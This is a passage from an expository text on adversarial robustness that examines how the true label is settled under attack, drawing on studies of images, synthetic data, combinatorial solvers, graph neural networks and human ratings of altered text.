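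Diochnos and colleagues object that Fawzi and colleagues' attack only guarantees that the classifier's answer changes, and the new answer may be correct. A perfect classifier always gives the true label, so for such a classifier, a theorem with this guarantee shows that small changes to the input often change the true label. The fixed-label definition assumes that small changes leave the true label the same, and this assumption fails for that data.

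### Do the limits apply to real images?

Points on a sphere vary equally in every direction, but Gilmer and colleagues found that MNIST digits vary much more in a few directions than in the others. To see what this means for their theorem, they marked as errors the roughly 1% of digits furthest out along one of the directions of greatest variation. The average L2 distance from a digit to this artificial error region was 6.59, more than twice the distance between the closest 4 and 9 in the dataset. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3.

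An error rate of about 1% therefore doesn't force errors to be close to most MNIST digits, and the network's errors were about five times closer than they had to be. An error region placed along a direction of little variation was close to the data, at an average distance of 0.084, even though it contained only 0.01% of the data. On MNIST, the location of a model's errors can matter far more than their number. No real model produced the artificial region, so the test doesn't show that a classifier with well-placed errors is easy to train.

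*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that the sphere result alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice, partly because real images may lie near a structured surface with far fewer dimensions than the number of pixels. This suggests the other geometric explanation, in which attacks succeed by stepping off that surface. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, point out that an attacker has many directions for leaving the surface if the space around it has many more dimensions.

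### Letters from a known process

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this second explanation with synthetic letters. Their program picks a letter from A to J and one of 1,000 fonts, then shifts, slants, resizes and rotates the letter at random. An attacker can change the pixels directly, or change the position, slant, size and rotation while keeping the letter and font. The latter attack always produces an image the program could have made.

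They define an adversarial example by its true label. For a model f and an input with label y, an altered input x̃ is adversarial if

$$f(\tilde{x})\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad p(y|\tilde{x})>p(y'|\tilde{x})\ \text{ for every other class } y'$$

where p is the probability under the process that generates the data. The second condition uses the Bayes-optimal classifier as the reference classifier, and the original label must still be the most probable one.

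A toy case shows why the true label matters. Suppose every input of class +1 is at 0, every input of class −1 is at ε, and an attacker can move an input by ε. Under the fixed-label definition, an input moved from 0 to ε keeps the label +1. The model would then have to answer +1 for the altered input and −1 for an ordinary input at the same point, so no rule can have a robust error below 50%. But the true label at ε is −1, so under the true-label definition, the rule that classifies both points correctly has no adversarial examples.

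Stutz and colleagues make the same objection to the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved, because the attack in that task also changes the most probable class. They accept that another definition could lead to a different conclusion.

In the experiments, pixel attacks produced images outside the set of possible letters. Among the images that the program could have made with the same letter and font, the closest to the attacked image was almost always the original. In networks trained on between 250 and 40,000 images, more training data reduced both ordinary errors and the success of attacks that stayed among possible letters, but hardly affected the success of pixel attacks. It therefore seems that attacks that stay among possible letters find ordinary errors, which more data can correct, while robustness to pixel changes is largely a separate problem.

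Adversarial training against pixel attacks made the networks less accurate, but in this task, at least, 1.5 to 2 times as much training data made up the loss.

In most experiments where the team had to learn the generator from data, they used a separate one for each class, which kept attacks within the class. When they used one generator for all classes, attacks sometimes turned one character into another. Training still used the original labels for those images, and it made the networks slightly less accurate than ordinary training did.

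However, the known process does not determine every label. A pixel attack produces images that the program could never make, so the probabilities in the definition do not exist for them. Stutz and colleagues scored these images against the original label. They allowed L∞ changes of up to 0.3, and other researchers have changed what people saw in some MNIST digits with changes of that size. Some of the pixel attacks by Stutz and colleagues may therefore have changed the letter.

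### Recalculating the label after each attack

In the letter experiments, no small change of position or slant turns an A into a B, because the letter is chosen separately from both. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, designed a task in which one class can change gradually into the other. Each image shows a curve, and the classifier has to say whether the curve crosses itself. A program turns 1,200 random numbers into 100 points, joins them with straight lines and checks whether any of the lines cross. An attacker who changes the numbers can run the same check to find the new curve's true label.

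They trained a standard image network on 66 million curves and compared attacks on the 1,200 numbers with attacks on the pixels.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 98.75% |
| Most effective attack on the 1,200 numbers, label recalculated | 94.8% |
| Attack on the pixels, L2 budget of 0.15 | 12.86% |
| The same pixel attack after training with random noise | 92.84% |

Larger changes to the 1,200 numbers were less effective. They altered more true labels, but they also tended to move curves well past the true boundary, where the new label was easy to identify. A test that kept the original labels would have counted every correct new answer as a failure.

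Because Kindermans and Staats could recalculate labels, they could also estimate how difficult each image was by finding the smallest change to the numbers that would change its true label. About 6% of ordinary curves were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 53% of the curves that the network misclassified without an attack. They call errors this close to the boundary excusable. But pixel attacks worked on easy and difficult curves alike. After training with noise, most of the remaining errors under the pixel attack were also excusable.

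The noise had an L2 size of about 4.8, compared with 0.15 for the attack, so training covered the region around each image that the attacker could reach. This fits Petersen and Zech's result for data that cover every input belonging to a class. The pixel attack still depends on the assumption that the original label stays correct, because the program assigns labels only to curves, not to arbitrary pictures. But a change of 0.15 across 3,600 pixels is very hard to see, so this assumption is much safer here than in the letter experiments.

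Kindermans and Staats doubt that noise would protect models trained on natural photographs as well. They used about 55 times as many images as ImageNet contains, all with exact labels. With only about 33,000 different curves, accuracy without an attack was 89.35%. Higher resolution also made the defence harder. When they doubled the width and height of the images, and the L2 budget to match, a network trained with noise had 88.52% accuracy under attack. Earlier tests of similar noise training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had found a much smaller benefit.

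### Problems with provable answers

Mathematical problems avoid the difficulty with pixel changes, because an altered problem still has a definite answer. In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) attacked networks trained to solve two kinds of mathematical problem. Solving each altered problem from scratch would take too long for large problems, so they looked for changes whose effect on the answer they could prove in advance.

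The first kind is satisfiability. A formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Geisler and colleagues allow three kinds of change:

- If a formula has a known solution, the attacker can add or remove terms as long as every clause still contains a term that the solution makes true. The same solution then still works.
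- If a formula has no solution, the attacker can remove terms as long as no clause becomes empty. Each clause becomes harder to satisfy, so there is still no solution.
- The attacker can also add or change clauses in a formula with no solution, as long as some group of clauses remains impossible to satisfy together.

The second is the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The attacker adds a city, so the right answer changes. Suppose P and Q are neighbours on the shortest route, and inserting the new city between them adds less distance than inserting it between any other two cities. Then the new shortest route is the old one with the new city between P and Q.

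Removing the new city from any route through all the cities leaves a route at least as long as the old best one. Putting the city back adds at least as much distance as inserting it between P and Q, so no route can be shorter than the proposed one. This proof depends on knowing the best original route. In the experiments, the original route came from a conventional solver whose answers Geisler and colleagues describe as near-optimal.

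With changes like these, the answer is known after a change of any size, so the budget only limits how far the new problem can be from the training data. For images, by contrast, the budget has to be small enough to preserve the label. Geisler and colleagues also conclude that the kind of trade-off that Suggala and colleagues analysed cannot arise here, because each problem has a definite answer and the test always uses it. A model that solved every problem would be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although training such a model may require more computing power than anyone has.

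The tested networks were far from this ideal. NeuroSAT, a network that decides whether formulas have solutions, was right on 89.1% of unaltered formulas with 10 to 40 variables and on 50.0% of attacked ones. Changing 0.2% of the terms made it miss more than half of the formulas that had solutions. Random changes did little harm. One travelling-salesman network, which predicts routes, gave routes more than 2% longer than the best ones after the attacker added five cities to a 20-city problem.

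Further training on a mixture of ordinary and attacked formulas raised NeuroSAT's accuracy under attack to 54.0% and its accuracy on unaltered formulas to 89.6%. Training on 10% more ordinary formulas improved neither. The gains are small, but accuracy and robustness rose together, as expected from the argument about the trade-off. However, training on the mixture lowered accuracy from 66.1% to 63.7% on one outside collection of formulas.

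These results are good evidence that models can look fragile even when no test inputs are mislabelled. They are weaker evidence about photographs, because no image class has the exact definition of correctness that a formula has. A network may also fail on hard logical problems because it lacks the capacity to solve them.

### Is the data or the training at fault?

Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, used images closer to natural ones and could still calculate the optimal classifier. For each of two classes, such as smiling and not smiling, they fitted a statistical model to real photographs of faces. Each model combines many bell-shaped distributions that can each vary widely in a few directions and only slightly in the rest. They then drew new images from these models. Since they knew how probable any image was under each class, they could find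 the Bayes-optimal answer by picking the class with the larger probability. They made 12 datasets of faces and three of digits this way.

Richardson and Weiss's images are somewhat blurred but recognisable. More advanced image generators would give sharper pictures, but *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) notes that these generators can miss part of the data and do not provide accurate probabilities. That paper uses the same kind of model as Richardson and Weiss to study optimal classifiers for MNIST.

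They proved that the optimal classifier can be either robust or fragile, depending on how the classes vary. If both classes have the same small spread in their narrowest directions, the optimal boundary runs midway between them. An attacker then has to move nearly any image by at least half the gap between the classes to change its classification. If one class is extremely narrow in some direction and the other is not, the optimal boundary lies very close to the narrow class.

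A one-dimensional example shows the second case. Suppose two equally common classes are both centred on 0, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1. The optimal rule picks the narrow class only for inputs between about −0.03 and 0.03. It is right nearly 99% of the time, but an attacker can change its answer for any input in that interval by moving the input by just over 0.03.

The number of dimensions matters in neither case, unlike in the sphere theorem. A point on a sphere of radius 1 has a fixed length, so the spread in each direction shrinks as dimensions are added. In Richardson and Weiss's theorems, the spread in each direction stays the same, so errors do not move closer.

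They then made two versions of each dataset, one with equal narrow spreads and one with very unequal spreads. For male and female faces, the average L2 change needed to flip the optimal classifier's answer was 3.3 in the first version, which visibly altered the face, and 0.9 in the second, which was almost impossible to see.

Richardson and Weiss count any change of answer as a successful attack. In the second result, the attack changes the most probable class but not the class a person sees, so whether that result reveals a mistake depends on the reference classifier, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Knowing exactly how the data were generated does not settle which standard to use.

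The version with equal spreads avoids this conflict, because the optimal classifier and a person would both keep their answers under small changes. Richardson and Weiss trained several kinds of model on this version, including support vector machines (SVMs), an older type of classifier that tries to leave a wide gap between classes. A linear SVM draws a flat boundary, while a radial basis function (RBF) SVM compares new images with training images and can draw a curved one. For smiling faces, the average change needed to fool each model was as follows.

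| Classifier | Average L2 change |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 3.14 |
| RBF SVM | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear SVM | 0.58 |

In all 15 datasets, the convolutional network, the standard type for images, was accurate but much easier to fool than the optimal classifier. Making it wider or deeper, or training it on up to a million images, did not help. Adversarial training with TRADES produced a robust network at only one of the settings tested, and that network was clearly less accurate than the optimal classifier. Since the RBF SVM learned a fairly robust rule from the same images, the network's weakness must come from the network itself or the way it learned, not from the data or the number of examples.

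The same ranking appeared when the models were trained on real photographs of faces and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a result from generated data also holds for natural images, but it supports only part of the conclusion. On CIFAR-10, the RBF SVM was on average 7% less accurate than the convolutional network. Nobody can calculate the optimal classifier for real photographs, so the comparison can't show whether any classifier is as accurate as the network and as robust as the SVM.

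## What happens with graphs, which people cannot judge by eye?

People can see what an altered photograph shows, but they can't tell by looking at a network of several thousand papers whether a few citations added by an attacker have changed the true labels. Most researchers who attack such networks assume that a few changes don't alter the true labels. Gosch and colleagues tested this assumption on artificial networks, where they could calculate a node's most probable class before and after each change.

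### Classifying a node by its connections

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. A node's degree is the number of edges it has. In Cora, a standard dataset, the nodes are 2,708 machine-learning papers and the 5,278 edges are citations between them. Each paper has features, which record the words it contains, and a class, which is one of seven subject areas. Node classification is the task of predicting a node's class from the features and the edges. The edges help because papers tend to cite others on the same subject. On average, a Cora paper has 3.16 edges to papers of its own class and 0.74 to papers of other classes.

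A graph neural network (GNN) combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. The graph convolutional network (GCN), a common type, replaces the numbers describing each node with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' numbers, transforms the result using learned weights, and repeats the process. After two rounds, the prediction for a paper depends on papers up to two citations away. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network, uses only the node's own features, so changing the edges cannot affect its prediction.

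In the attacks considered here, the attacker adds or removes edges. A local budget limits the number of changes at one node, and a global budget limits the total number. In Cora, a global budget of 5% allows 263 changes, and the attacker can make many of them at a single node. Even a local budget of four exceeds the degree of many nodes.

Some researchers also require an attack to preserve a property of the whole graph, such as the number of nodes with each degree. Gosch and colleagues show that an attack can meet this requirement and still change the true labels. Suppose one edge in a citation network joins two papers on subject A and another joins two papers on subject B. An attacker can swap the ends so that both edges run between A and B. Every paper keeps its degree, but enough swaps turn a network where papers cite their own subject into one where they cite the other.

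### A random graph with known probabilities

To find out when a label changes, the team used a contextual stochastic block model, a program that builds a graph one node at a time. For each new node, the program does the following:

1. It picks class A or B with equal probability.
2. It draws 21 features from bell curves whose centres depend on the class. The centres of the two classes are K standard deviations apart, so a larger K makes the features more informative.
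3. It considers every existing node in turn and adds an edge with probability p = 0.63% if the two nodes have the same class, or q = 0.15% if they do not.

The training graphs have 1,000 nodes, about 500 in each class. On average, a node has about 3.2 edges within its class and 0.7 to the other class, as in Cora. For each test, the team added one new node to a training graph and classified it. They did this 1,000 times per graph, with ten graphs for each value of K.

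Because the probabilities are known, anyone can calculate the odds that a node belongs to class A. Let a and b be the numbers of its neighbours in each class, N with subscripts A and B the numbers of nodes in each class, and f(x) with the same subscripts the probability density of the node's features under each class. Then

$$\frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(B)}=\frac{f_A(x)}{f_B(x)}\times\left[\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}\right]^{a-b}\times\left[\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]^{N_A-N_B}$$

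The first factor is the evidence from the features and the second is from the edges. The third comes from absent edges and is usually close to 1. For example, it is about 0.87 if class A has 30 more nodes than class B. The Bayes-optimal classifier predicts A if the odds are above 1 and B if they are below.

Unlike a Bayes-optimal classifier for photographs, the one for these graphs is defined for every altered input, because the program that generates the graphs could produce any pattern of edges, even very unlikely ones.

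Another possible standard is the class the program picked in the first step. The program records this class, and later changes to the edges do not alter the record. *Optimal Robust Community Detection* (2026) takes the original class as the truth. It studies how accurately an algorithm can recover the original classes in a similar random graph without features after an adversary has corrupted the edges. *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (2026) allows more general corruption, and its algorithm needs a labelling oracle to recover even part of the original structure.

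The Bayes-optimal classifier, by contrast, treats every edge as genuine. The right standard depends on what the edges mean. Forging citations to a paper doesn't change its subject, but if someone takes over a social-media account and uses it to make new contacts, those contacts are real evidence about who is using the account now. Gosch and colleagues discuss defences with the second kind of case in mind.

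### How few edges change the most probable class

With these values of p and q, each neighbour from a node's own class multiplies the odds for that class by about 4.2, and each from the other class divides them by 4.2. The table shows what happens to a node with three neighbours from its own class and one from the other as an attacker adds edges to nodes in the other class. It leaves out the effects of features and absent edges.

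| Edges added | Odds for the original class | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.8 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |
| 2 | Even | 50% |
| 3 | 1 to 4.2 | 19% |

The third added edge changes the most probable class. Removing an edge to a neighbour of the same class has the same effect on the odds as adding an edge to a node of the other class. Gosch and colleagues proved that any mixture of these two moves lets an attacker change the Bayes-optimal answer in the fewest possible steps.

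The attacker must add more edges when the node's features are informative. For a node whose features lie at the centre of its class, they multiply the odds by e to the power K²/2. At K = 1 this factor is 1.6, less than the effect of one edge, so the node in the example still changes class at the third added edge. At K = 3 the factor is 90, and the attacker needs six edges.

To see how often common budgets allow a label to change, the team used the whole budget to add edges to the other class, then recalculated the Bayes-optimal answer. The first two columns give the best possible classifier's accuracy on unaltered nodes. The others give the percentage of nodes whose most probable class changed.

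| K | Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy, features and edges | 1 change | 2 changes | 4 changes | Changes equal to degree | Degree plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 89.7% | 14.3% | 35.9% | 76.5% | 75.7% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 25.7% | 66.6% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 2.0 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 14.1% | 47.0% | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| 3.0 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 25.7% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
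| 5.0 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

At K = 1, changing one edge is enough to make the other class more likely for 9.1% of nodes, and a budget of the node's degree plus two edges is enough for 99.4%. The second figure is so high because the larger budget can leave even a node whose neighbours all share its class with two more neighbours from the other class than from its own. The edges then favour the other class by about 18 to 1, and features this weak rarely outweigh them. At K = 5 the features nearly determine the class by themselves, so changing the edges seldom matters.

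These percentages are the shares of nodes for which at least one allowed change alters the label. Other changes within the same budget preserve the label, and some of those are real adversarial examples because they make GNNs misclassify the node. But a model whose predictions stay the same under every allowed change cannot classify all the altered nodes correctly. With a budget of three at K = 1, it would misclassify 47% of the altered nodes the team made.

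### Measuring robustness past the change of label

Gosch and colleagues then measured how much of a model's apparent robustness comes after the true label has changed. For each test node v, let r(v) be the number of edge changes that the model f withstands within the budget. Let r with subscript g be the number it withstands before the reference classifier g changes its answer. Dividing each number by the node's degree and averaging over the nodes gives

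$$R(f)=\operatorname{mean}_v\frac{r(v)}{\deg(v)},\qquad R(f,g)=\operatorname{mean}_v\frac{r_g(v)}{\deg(v)},\qquad R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

Suppose the node with four neighbours has a budget of four edge changes, and the model's answer stays the same through all four. The model's ordinary robustness on this node is 4/4 = 1. If the Bayes-optimal answer changes at the third edge, only the first two changes count towards R(f,g), which is 2/4 = 0.5. Half of the measured robustness is therefore over-robustness.

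The team first used a weak attack, which connects the target to nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to the target's. With a budget equal to the target's degree and K = 0.5, 30.3% of the GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness. The MLP ignores edges, so it never changes its answer under this attack, and its figure of 35.6% was the highest the attack could produce. By this measure, the GCN behaved much like the MLP.

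These networks had only ordinary training, unlike the over-robust MNIST models, so their over-robustness probably comes from the information they use. A GCN receives the features of a node's neighbours but not their recorded classes, which the Bayes-optimal classifier uses directly. At K = 0.5, even the best classifier using features alone identifies a node's class only 59.0% of the time, so a GCN has little chance of detecting that a new neighbour comes from the other class. The attack makes this harder by choosing neighbours with similar features.

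### Label propagation as a remedy

Label propagation is an older method that uses the recorded classes and ignores features. Each labelled node starts with a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. At every step, a node's scores become a mixture of its neighbours' scores and its own starting scores:

$$F_t=\alpha SF_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)Y$$

Y holds the starting scores, F holds the current scores, and S holds the edges, each scaled by the degrees of the nodes it joins. α sets how much weight a node's neighbours receive. After many steps, each node takes the class with its highest score.

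The node in the example starts with three neighbours in its original class and one in the other class. After three cross-class additions, it has three in the original class and four in the other. Label propagation therefore tends to change its prediction at about the same point as the Bayes-optimal classifier, although more distant nodes also affect the scores.

To combine the method with a neural network, the team used the network's predictions as the starting scores of unlabelled nodes. This works on a network that is already trained. The table gives the results at K = 0.5, again with a budget equal to the degree. Nettack is a stronger attack that chooses edges by attacking a simpler substitute network. GR-BCD is stronger still, because it uses the slope of the attacked model's loss.

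| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Over-robustness, weak attack | Over-robustness, Nettack | Over-robustness, GR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 57.2% | 35.6% | 26.4% | – |
| MLP with label propagation | 88.8% | 14.8% | 6.9% | – |
| GCN | 71.5% | 30.3% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
| GCN with label propagation | 86.1% | 20.9% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Label propagation alone | 89.2% | 13.7% | 5.4% | – |

Adding label propagation to the GCN reduced its over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9% under the weak attack and raised its accuracy by almost 15 percentage points. The accuracy gain depends on weak features, and at K = 3 accuracy fell slightly, from 94.0% to 93.2%. Label propagation alone was the most accurate at K = 0.5, but its accuracy stayed at 89.2% for every K because it cannot use better features. Under Nettack, the MLP with label propagation was the model most robust to changes that preserve the true label,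 for K up to 3.

The GCN's figure falls to 11.4% under Nettack because a strong attack often makes the GCN fail before the true label changes, leaving less robustness beyond that point. The measure therefore depends on both the model and the attack, and a low value under a strong attack can simply mean that the model is fragile. The MLP's 26.4% shows that if a model withstood Nettack at this budget, more than a quarter of its measured robustness would be a mistake.

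The team found similar levels of over-robustness on a second random graph model, in which new nodes are more likely to connect to nodes that already have many edges. On this model, forcing Nettack to preserve the degree distribution made almost no difference.

### When the choice of label changes a ranking

A researcher who only wants to know which of several models is most robust may not need the true labels. Under the Nettack and GR-BCD attacks, the usual fixed-label measure and the measure that stops when the true label changes ranked the models in nearly the same order. Under Nettack, models changed places only when their scores were close.

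Under weak attacks, however, the choice of measure changed how some models ranked. The DICE attack adds edges to randomly chosen nodes of the other class. By the usual measure, label propagation was always the least robust model against DICE, by a wide margin. When the team stopped counting at the point where the true label changed, label propagation was the most robust model for K up to 0.5. It changes its answer when the most probable class changes, and the usual measure treats this as a failure. Some rankings also changed under SGA, an attack slightly weaker than Nettack.

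This gives researchers a reason to use strong attacks designed for the model under test, even on real graphs, where nobody can calculate the true label. But the evidence comes from artificial graphs and from models without robustness training. If a defence made a model withstand strong attacks, the model would no longer fail before the true label changed, and the fixed-label ranking could become unreliable again.

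### Optimal robustness without a loss of accuracy

Suggala and colleagues had proved, for independent inputs, that robustness to label-preserving changes need not cost accuracy. Nodes are not independent, because edges connect them. Gosch and colleagues extended the theorem to the classification of one new node in a graph and added a penalty for over-robustness. Their objective is

$$L(f)+\lambda\left[\lambda_1L_{\text{adv}}(f,g)+\lambda_2L_{\text{over}}(f,g)\right]$$

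L is the ordinary error. The other two terms are the probabilities that the new node has an adversarial example and an over-robust example. The weights can be any non-negative numbers. If the reference classifier g is Bayes-optimal, and the set of models under consideration includes a Bayes-optimal one, then every model that minimises the objective is Bayes-optimal.

The proof follows the one for independent inputs. The added penalty is also zero for a Bayes-optimal model, because the model changes its answer whenever the reference classifier does. The proof assumes that ties between classes have probability zero.

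The theorem shows that such a model exists in the set, but not that training will find it. Gosch and colleagues leave open whether common GNNs are flexible enough to represent a Bayes-optimal rule. The result also applies only to a single new node in a graph whose other labels are all known, whereas many real datasets have labels for just a few nodes.

Robustness by itself does not guarantee accuracy either. With two classes, a rule that always gives the opposite of the Bayes-optimal answer has no adversarial or over-robust examples, because both definitions require the model to be right about the original node. Both penalties are therefore zero, but at K = 1 the rule is right only 8.3% of the time, so the objective still has to include the ordinary error.

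### From artificial graphs to Cora-ML

Nobody knows the process that generates real citations, so the team could not calculate true labels for Cora-ML, a related network of 2,810 papers. Instead, they measured how many added edges it takes to change a GCN's prediction. For each correctly classified paper, they chose a wrong class and connected the paper to the most similar papers in that class, one by one, until the prediction changed. For papers with only one citation, the median was more than 10 added edges.

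On the artificial graphs, when K was 3 or less, the average number of edge changes needed to change a node's most probable class was no more than the node's degree. Gosch and colleagues therefore conjecture that the GCN is over-robust on the quarter of Cora-ML papers whose predicted class is hardest to change.

The formula for the artificial graphs gives some idea of how strong the features would have to be to justify such robustness. Based on the edges alone, if a node has one neighbour of its own class and ten added neighbours of the other, the odds against its original class are more than 400,000 to 1. Features typically outweigh such odds only once K is slightly above 5, where the features alone identify the class more than 99% of the time. The GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML was 87.1%, which suggests that the words in a paper are much less informative. The comparison is rough because Cora-ML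 has seven classes and real citations do not follow the model.

Adding label propagation made the GCN's answers easier to change on Cora-ML and four other citation networks. It had little effect on accuracy, which on Cora-ML was 86.7% with label propagation and 87.1% without. The team take this as evidence that label propagation reduces over-robustness on real graphs too. But the same pattern would appear if label propagation made the model easier to fool while the true label stayed the same. Telling the two explanations apart would require a reference classifier. One could also argue that if an attacker has forged the citations, a paper's original subject is always the right answer, so the GCN is right to keep it.

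### Smaller budgets and later studies

Later work has mostly changed the attacks and budgets, without calculating new labels. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, cite the results on artificial graphs as a reason to limit the changes at each node as well as in the whole graph. For most datasets, they limit the number of changes at each node to half its degree.

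On a small social network, a flexible GNN adversarially trained with only a global budget learned to ignore the edges almost completely, but it still used them when trained with local limits. On the citation network Citeseer, the same type of model trained with local limits had an accuracy of 73.7% without an attack and 70.1% after an attack on up to 25% of the edges. An ordinary GCN had accuracies of 72.0% and 45.3%.

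Limiting an attacker to changing half as many edges as a node has makes it less common for the node's true label to change, but does not rule it out. If a node has five neighbours, three from its own class and two from the other, the attacker can change two edges. Judging by the edges alone, the odds then go from 4.2 to 1 in favour of the original class to 4.2 to 1 against it. The accuracy figures for Citeseer use the recorded labels, so if a model correctly changed its answer on such a node, they would count that as an error.

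The same paper identifies a flaw in earlier tests, which included the test nodes in the training graph. A model could memorize the clean graph and use it in place of any altered one, so its fixed-label score under attack would equal its ordinary accuracy. Measured against the Bayes-optimal answer for the altered graph, that model would be as over-robust as an MLP. The paper's own tests avoid the flaw by keeping test nodes out of the training graph.

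Three papers from 2024 treat the problem differently. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* still uses an edge count as its "imperceptibility constraint". *AHSG* states that changes in a graph's meaning remain underexplored, even though an attack can alter that meaning significantly with a budget that is tiny for the whole graph. It proposes an attack meant to preserve the main meaning. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* moves beyond citation networks to data such as Reddit threads, whose structure is easier to interpret, and measures how noticeable the change in meaning is for some of its attacks.

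Another option is a task whose answer a program can recompute. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) tests networks that count small patterns in a graph, such as triangles. As with satisfiability formulas, the correct answer is known even after large changes to the graph. Most uses of node classification have no such exact answer.

A simpler safeguard is to compare every model with one that ignores edges. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove limits on the damage an attacker can do by tampering with the training data. They include such a model, an MLP, in their tests of edge changes. Because the MLP is "infinitely" robust to these changes, they treat any certified accuracy below the MLP's as trivial, and they dismiss an earlier method that fell below it on every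 dataset they tested. This comparison prevents a GNN from getting credit just for ignoring the graph. But the certificates still use recorded labels, so a GNN that beats the MLP could keep some of its answers after the most probable class has changed.

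## How is the true answer settled for text and language models?

People can read an altered sentence and say what it means, which they can't do with a citation network. But while a pixel change can be too small to see, two different pieces of text are never entirely indistinguishable, as *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out. Researchers who alter text therefore need another reason to believe that the true label has stayed the same. When a language model answers in free text, they also need a way to decide whether its answer is right.

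### Why counting changed words does not work

Removing "not" from "the film is not good" changes one word and reverses the verdict. "Nobody should waste an evening on this" gives the same verdict as the original sentence but shares almost no words with it. A limit of one changed word therefore rules out the paraphrase but not the reversal. Pixel distances have a similar defect, but researchers working with photographs can reduce the problem by choosing a very small limit. With text, the smallest possible limit is one word, which is enough to remove "not".

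Most attacks on text therefore aim to preserve meaning instead of staying within a fixed distance. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) distinguishes preserving the meaning from preserving the label. The table shows how a change can preserve one without the other, with examples adapted from Morris and colleagues and from *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020).

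| Change | Task | Meaning | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why" becomes "wherefore" | Is the passage in modern or Early Modern English? | Same | Can change |
| "A summer's day" becomes "a winter's day" | Is the passage in modern or Early Modern English? | Changes | Same |
| "Young" fans who leave in disgust become "old" fans | Is the film review positive or negative? | Changes | Same |
| A "riveting" film becomes a "baffling" one | Is the film review positive or negative? | Changes | Can change |

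For most tasks, an edit that preserves a text's meaning also preserves its label, but requiring the same meaning rules out many edits that would leave the label unchanged. Some researchers instead test for over-robustness by deliberately changing the label with small edits. Wang, Wang and Yang recommend using both kinds of test.

### What readers make of altered sentences

Morris and colleagues checked two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms. They asked people to rate whether the changes preserved a passage's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. Earlier studies had often asked only whether two passages were similar, and people may call passages similar even when the few words that differ reverse the meaning.

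In one example, a review praising a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became one about a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The model's answer changed from positive to negative. The fixed-label definition counts this as a failure, although many readers would probably also call the new review negative.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked people directly for labels. They used nine attacks to alter film and service reviews of up to 50 words, and recruited 378 adults. Each participant read five altered and five original reviews in random order, never both versions of the same review, and marked each as positive or negative. Participants later compared other altered reviews with their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the attack had preserved the meaning.

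| Attack | Readers gave the recorded label | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original reviews) | 88.8% | – |
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 |
| All attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 |

The difference from the original reviews was not statistically significant for the first four attacks, but it was for the other five. For BAE's and CLARE's reviews, readers gave the recorded label little more often than they would by chance. Attacks that preserved more of the meaning tended to preserve the label too, but Kuleshov and PWWS had the same meaning score, and readers gave the recorded label 12 percentage points more often for Kuleshov.

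Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers put 28% of the altered reviews in a different class. Some of this is ordinary disagreement, since readers also differed from the recorded label on 11% of the originals. If the attacks clearly reversed the sentiment of some reviews and preserved it in the rest, and people read both kinds as reliably as the originals, then about 22% were reversed. If the attacks instead removed the sentiment from some reviews and people guessed on those, then about 44% lost it. The questionnaire offered only two answers, so its results can't distinguish these cases.

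The number of altered words had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the recorded label, although reviews with more altered words looked more suspicious and less clear. Limiting the number of changed words would not, then, have made these tests more valid. The study covers only short English reviews and one task. *Elephant in the Room (2020)*, which combined human and automatic checks, also found that most attacks fooled the classifiers but often failed to preserve the original label.

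### Using a similarity model as the judge

An attack program may try thousands of versions of a sentence, so a person can't check each one. Many programs instead use a similarity model, which scores how close two sentences are in meaning. The program accepts a change if the score is above a threshold.

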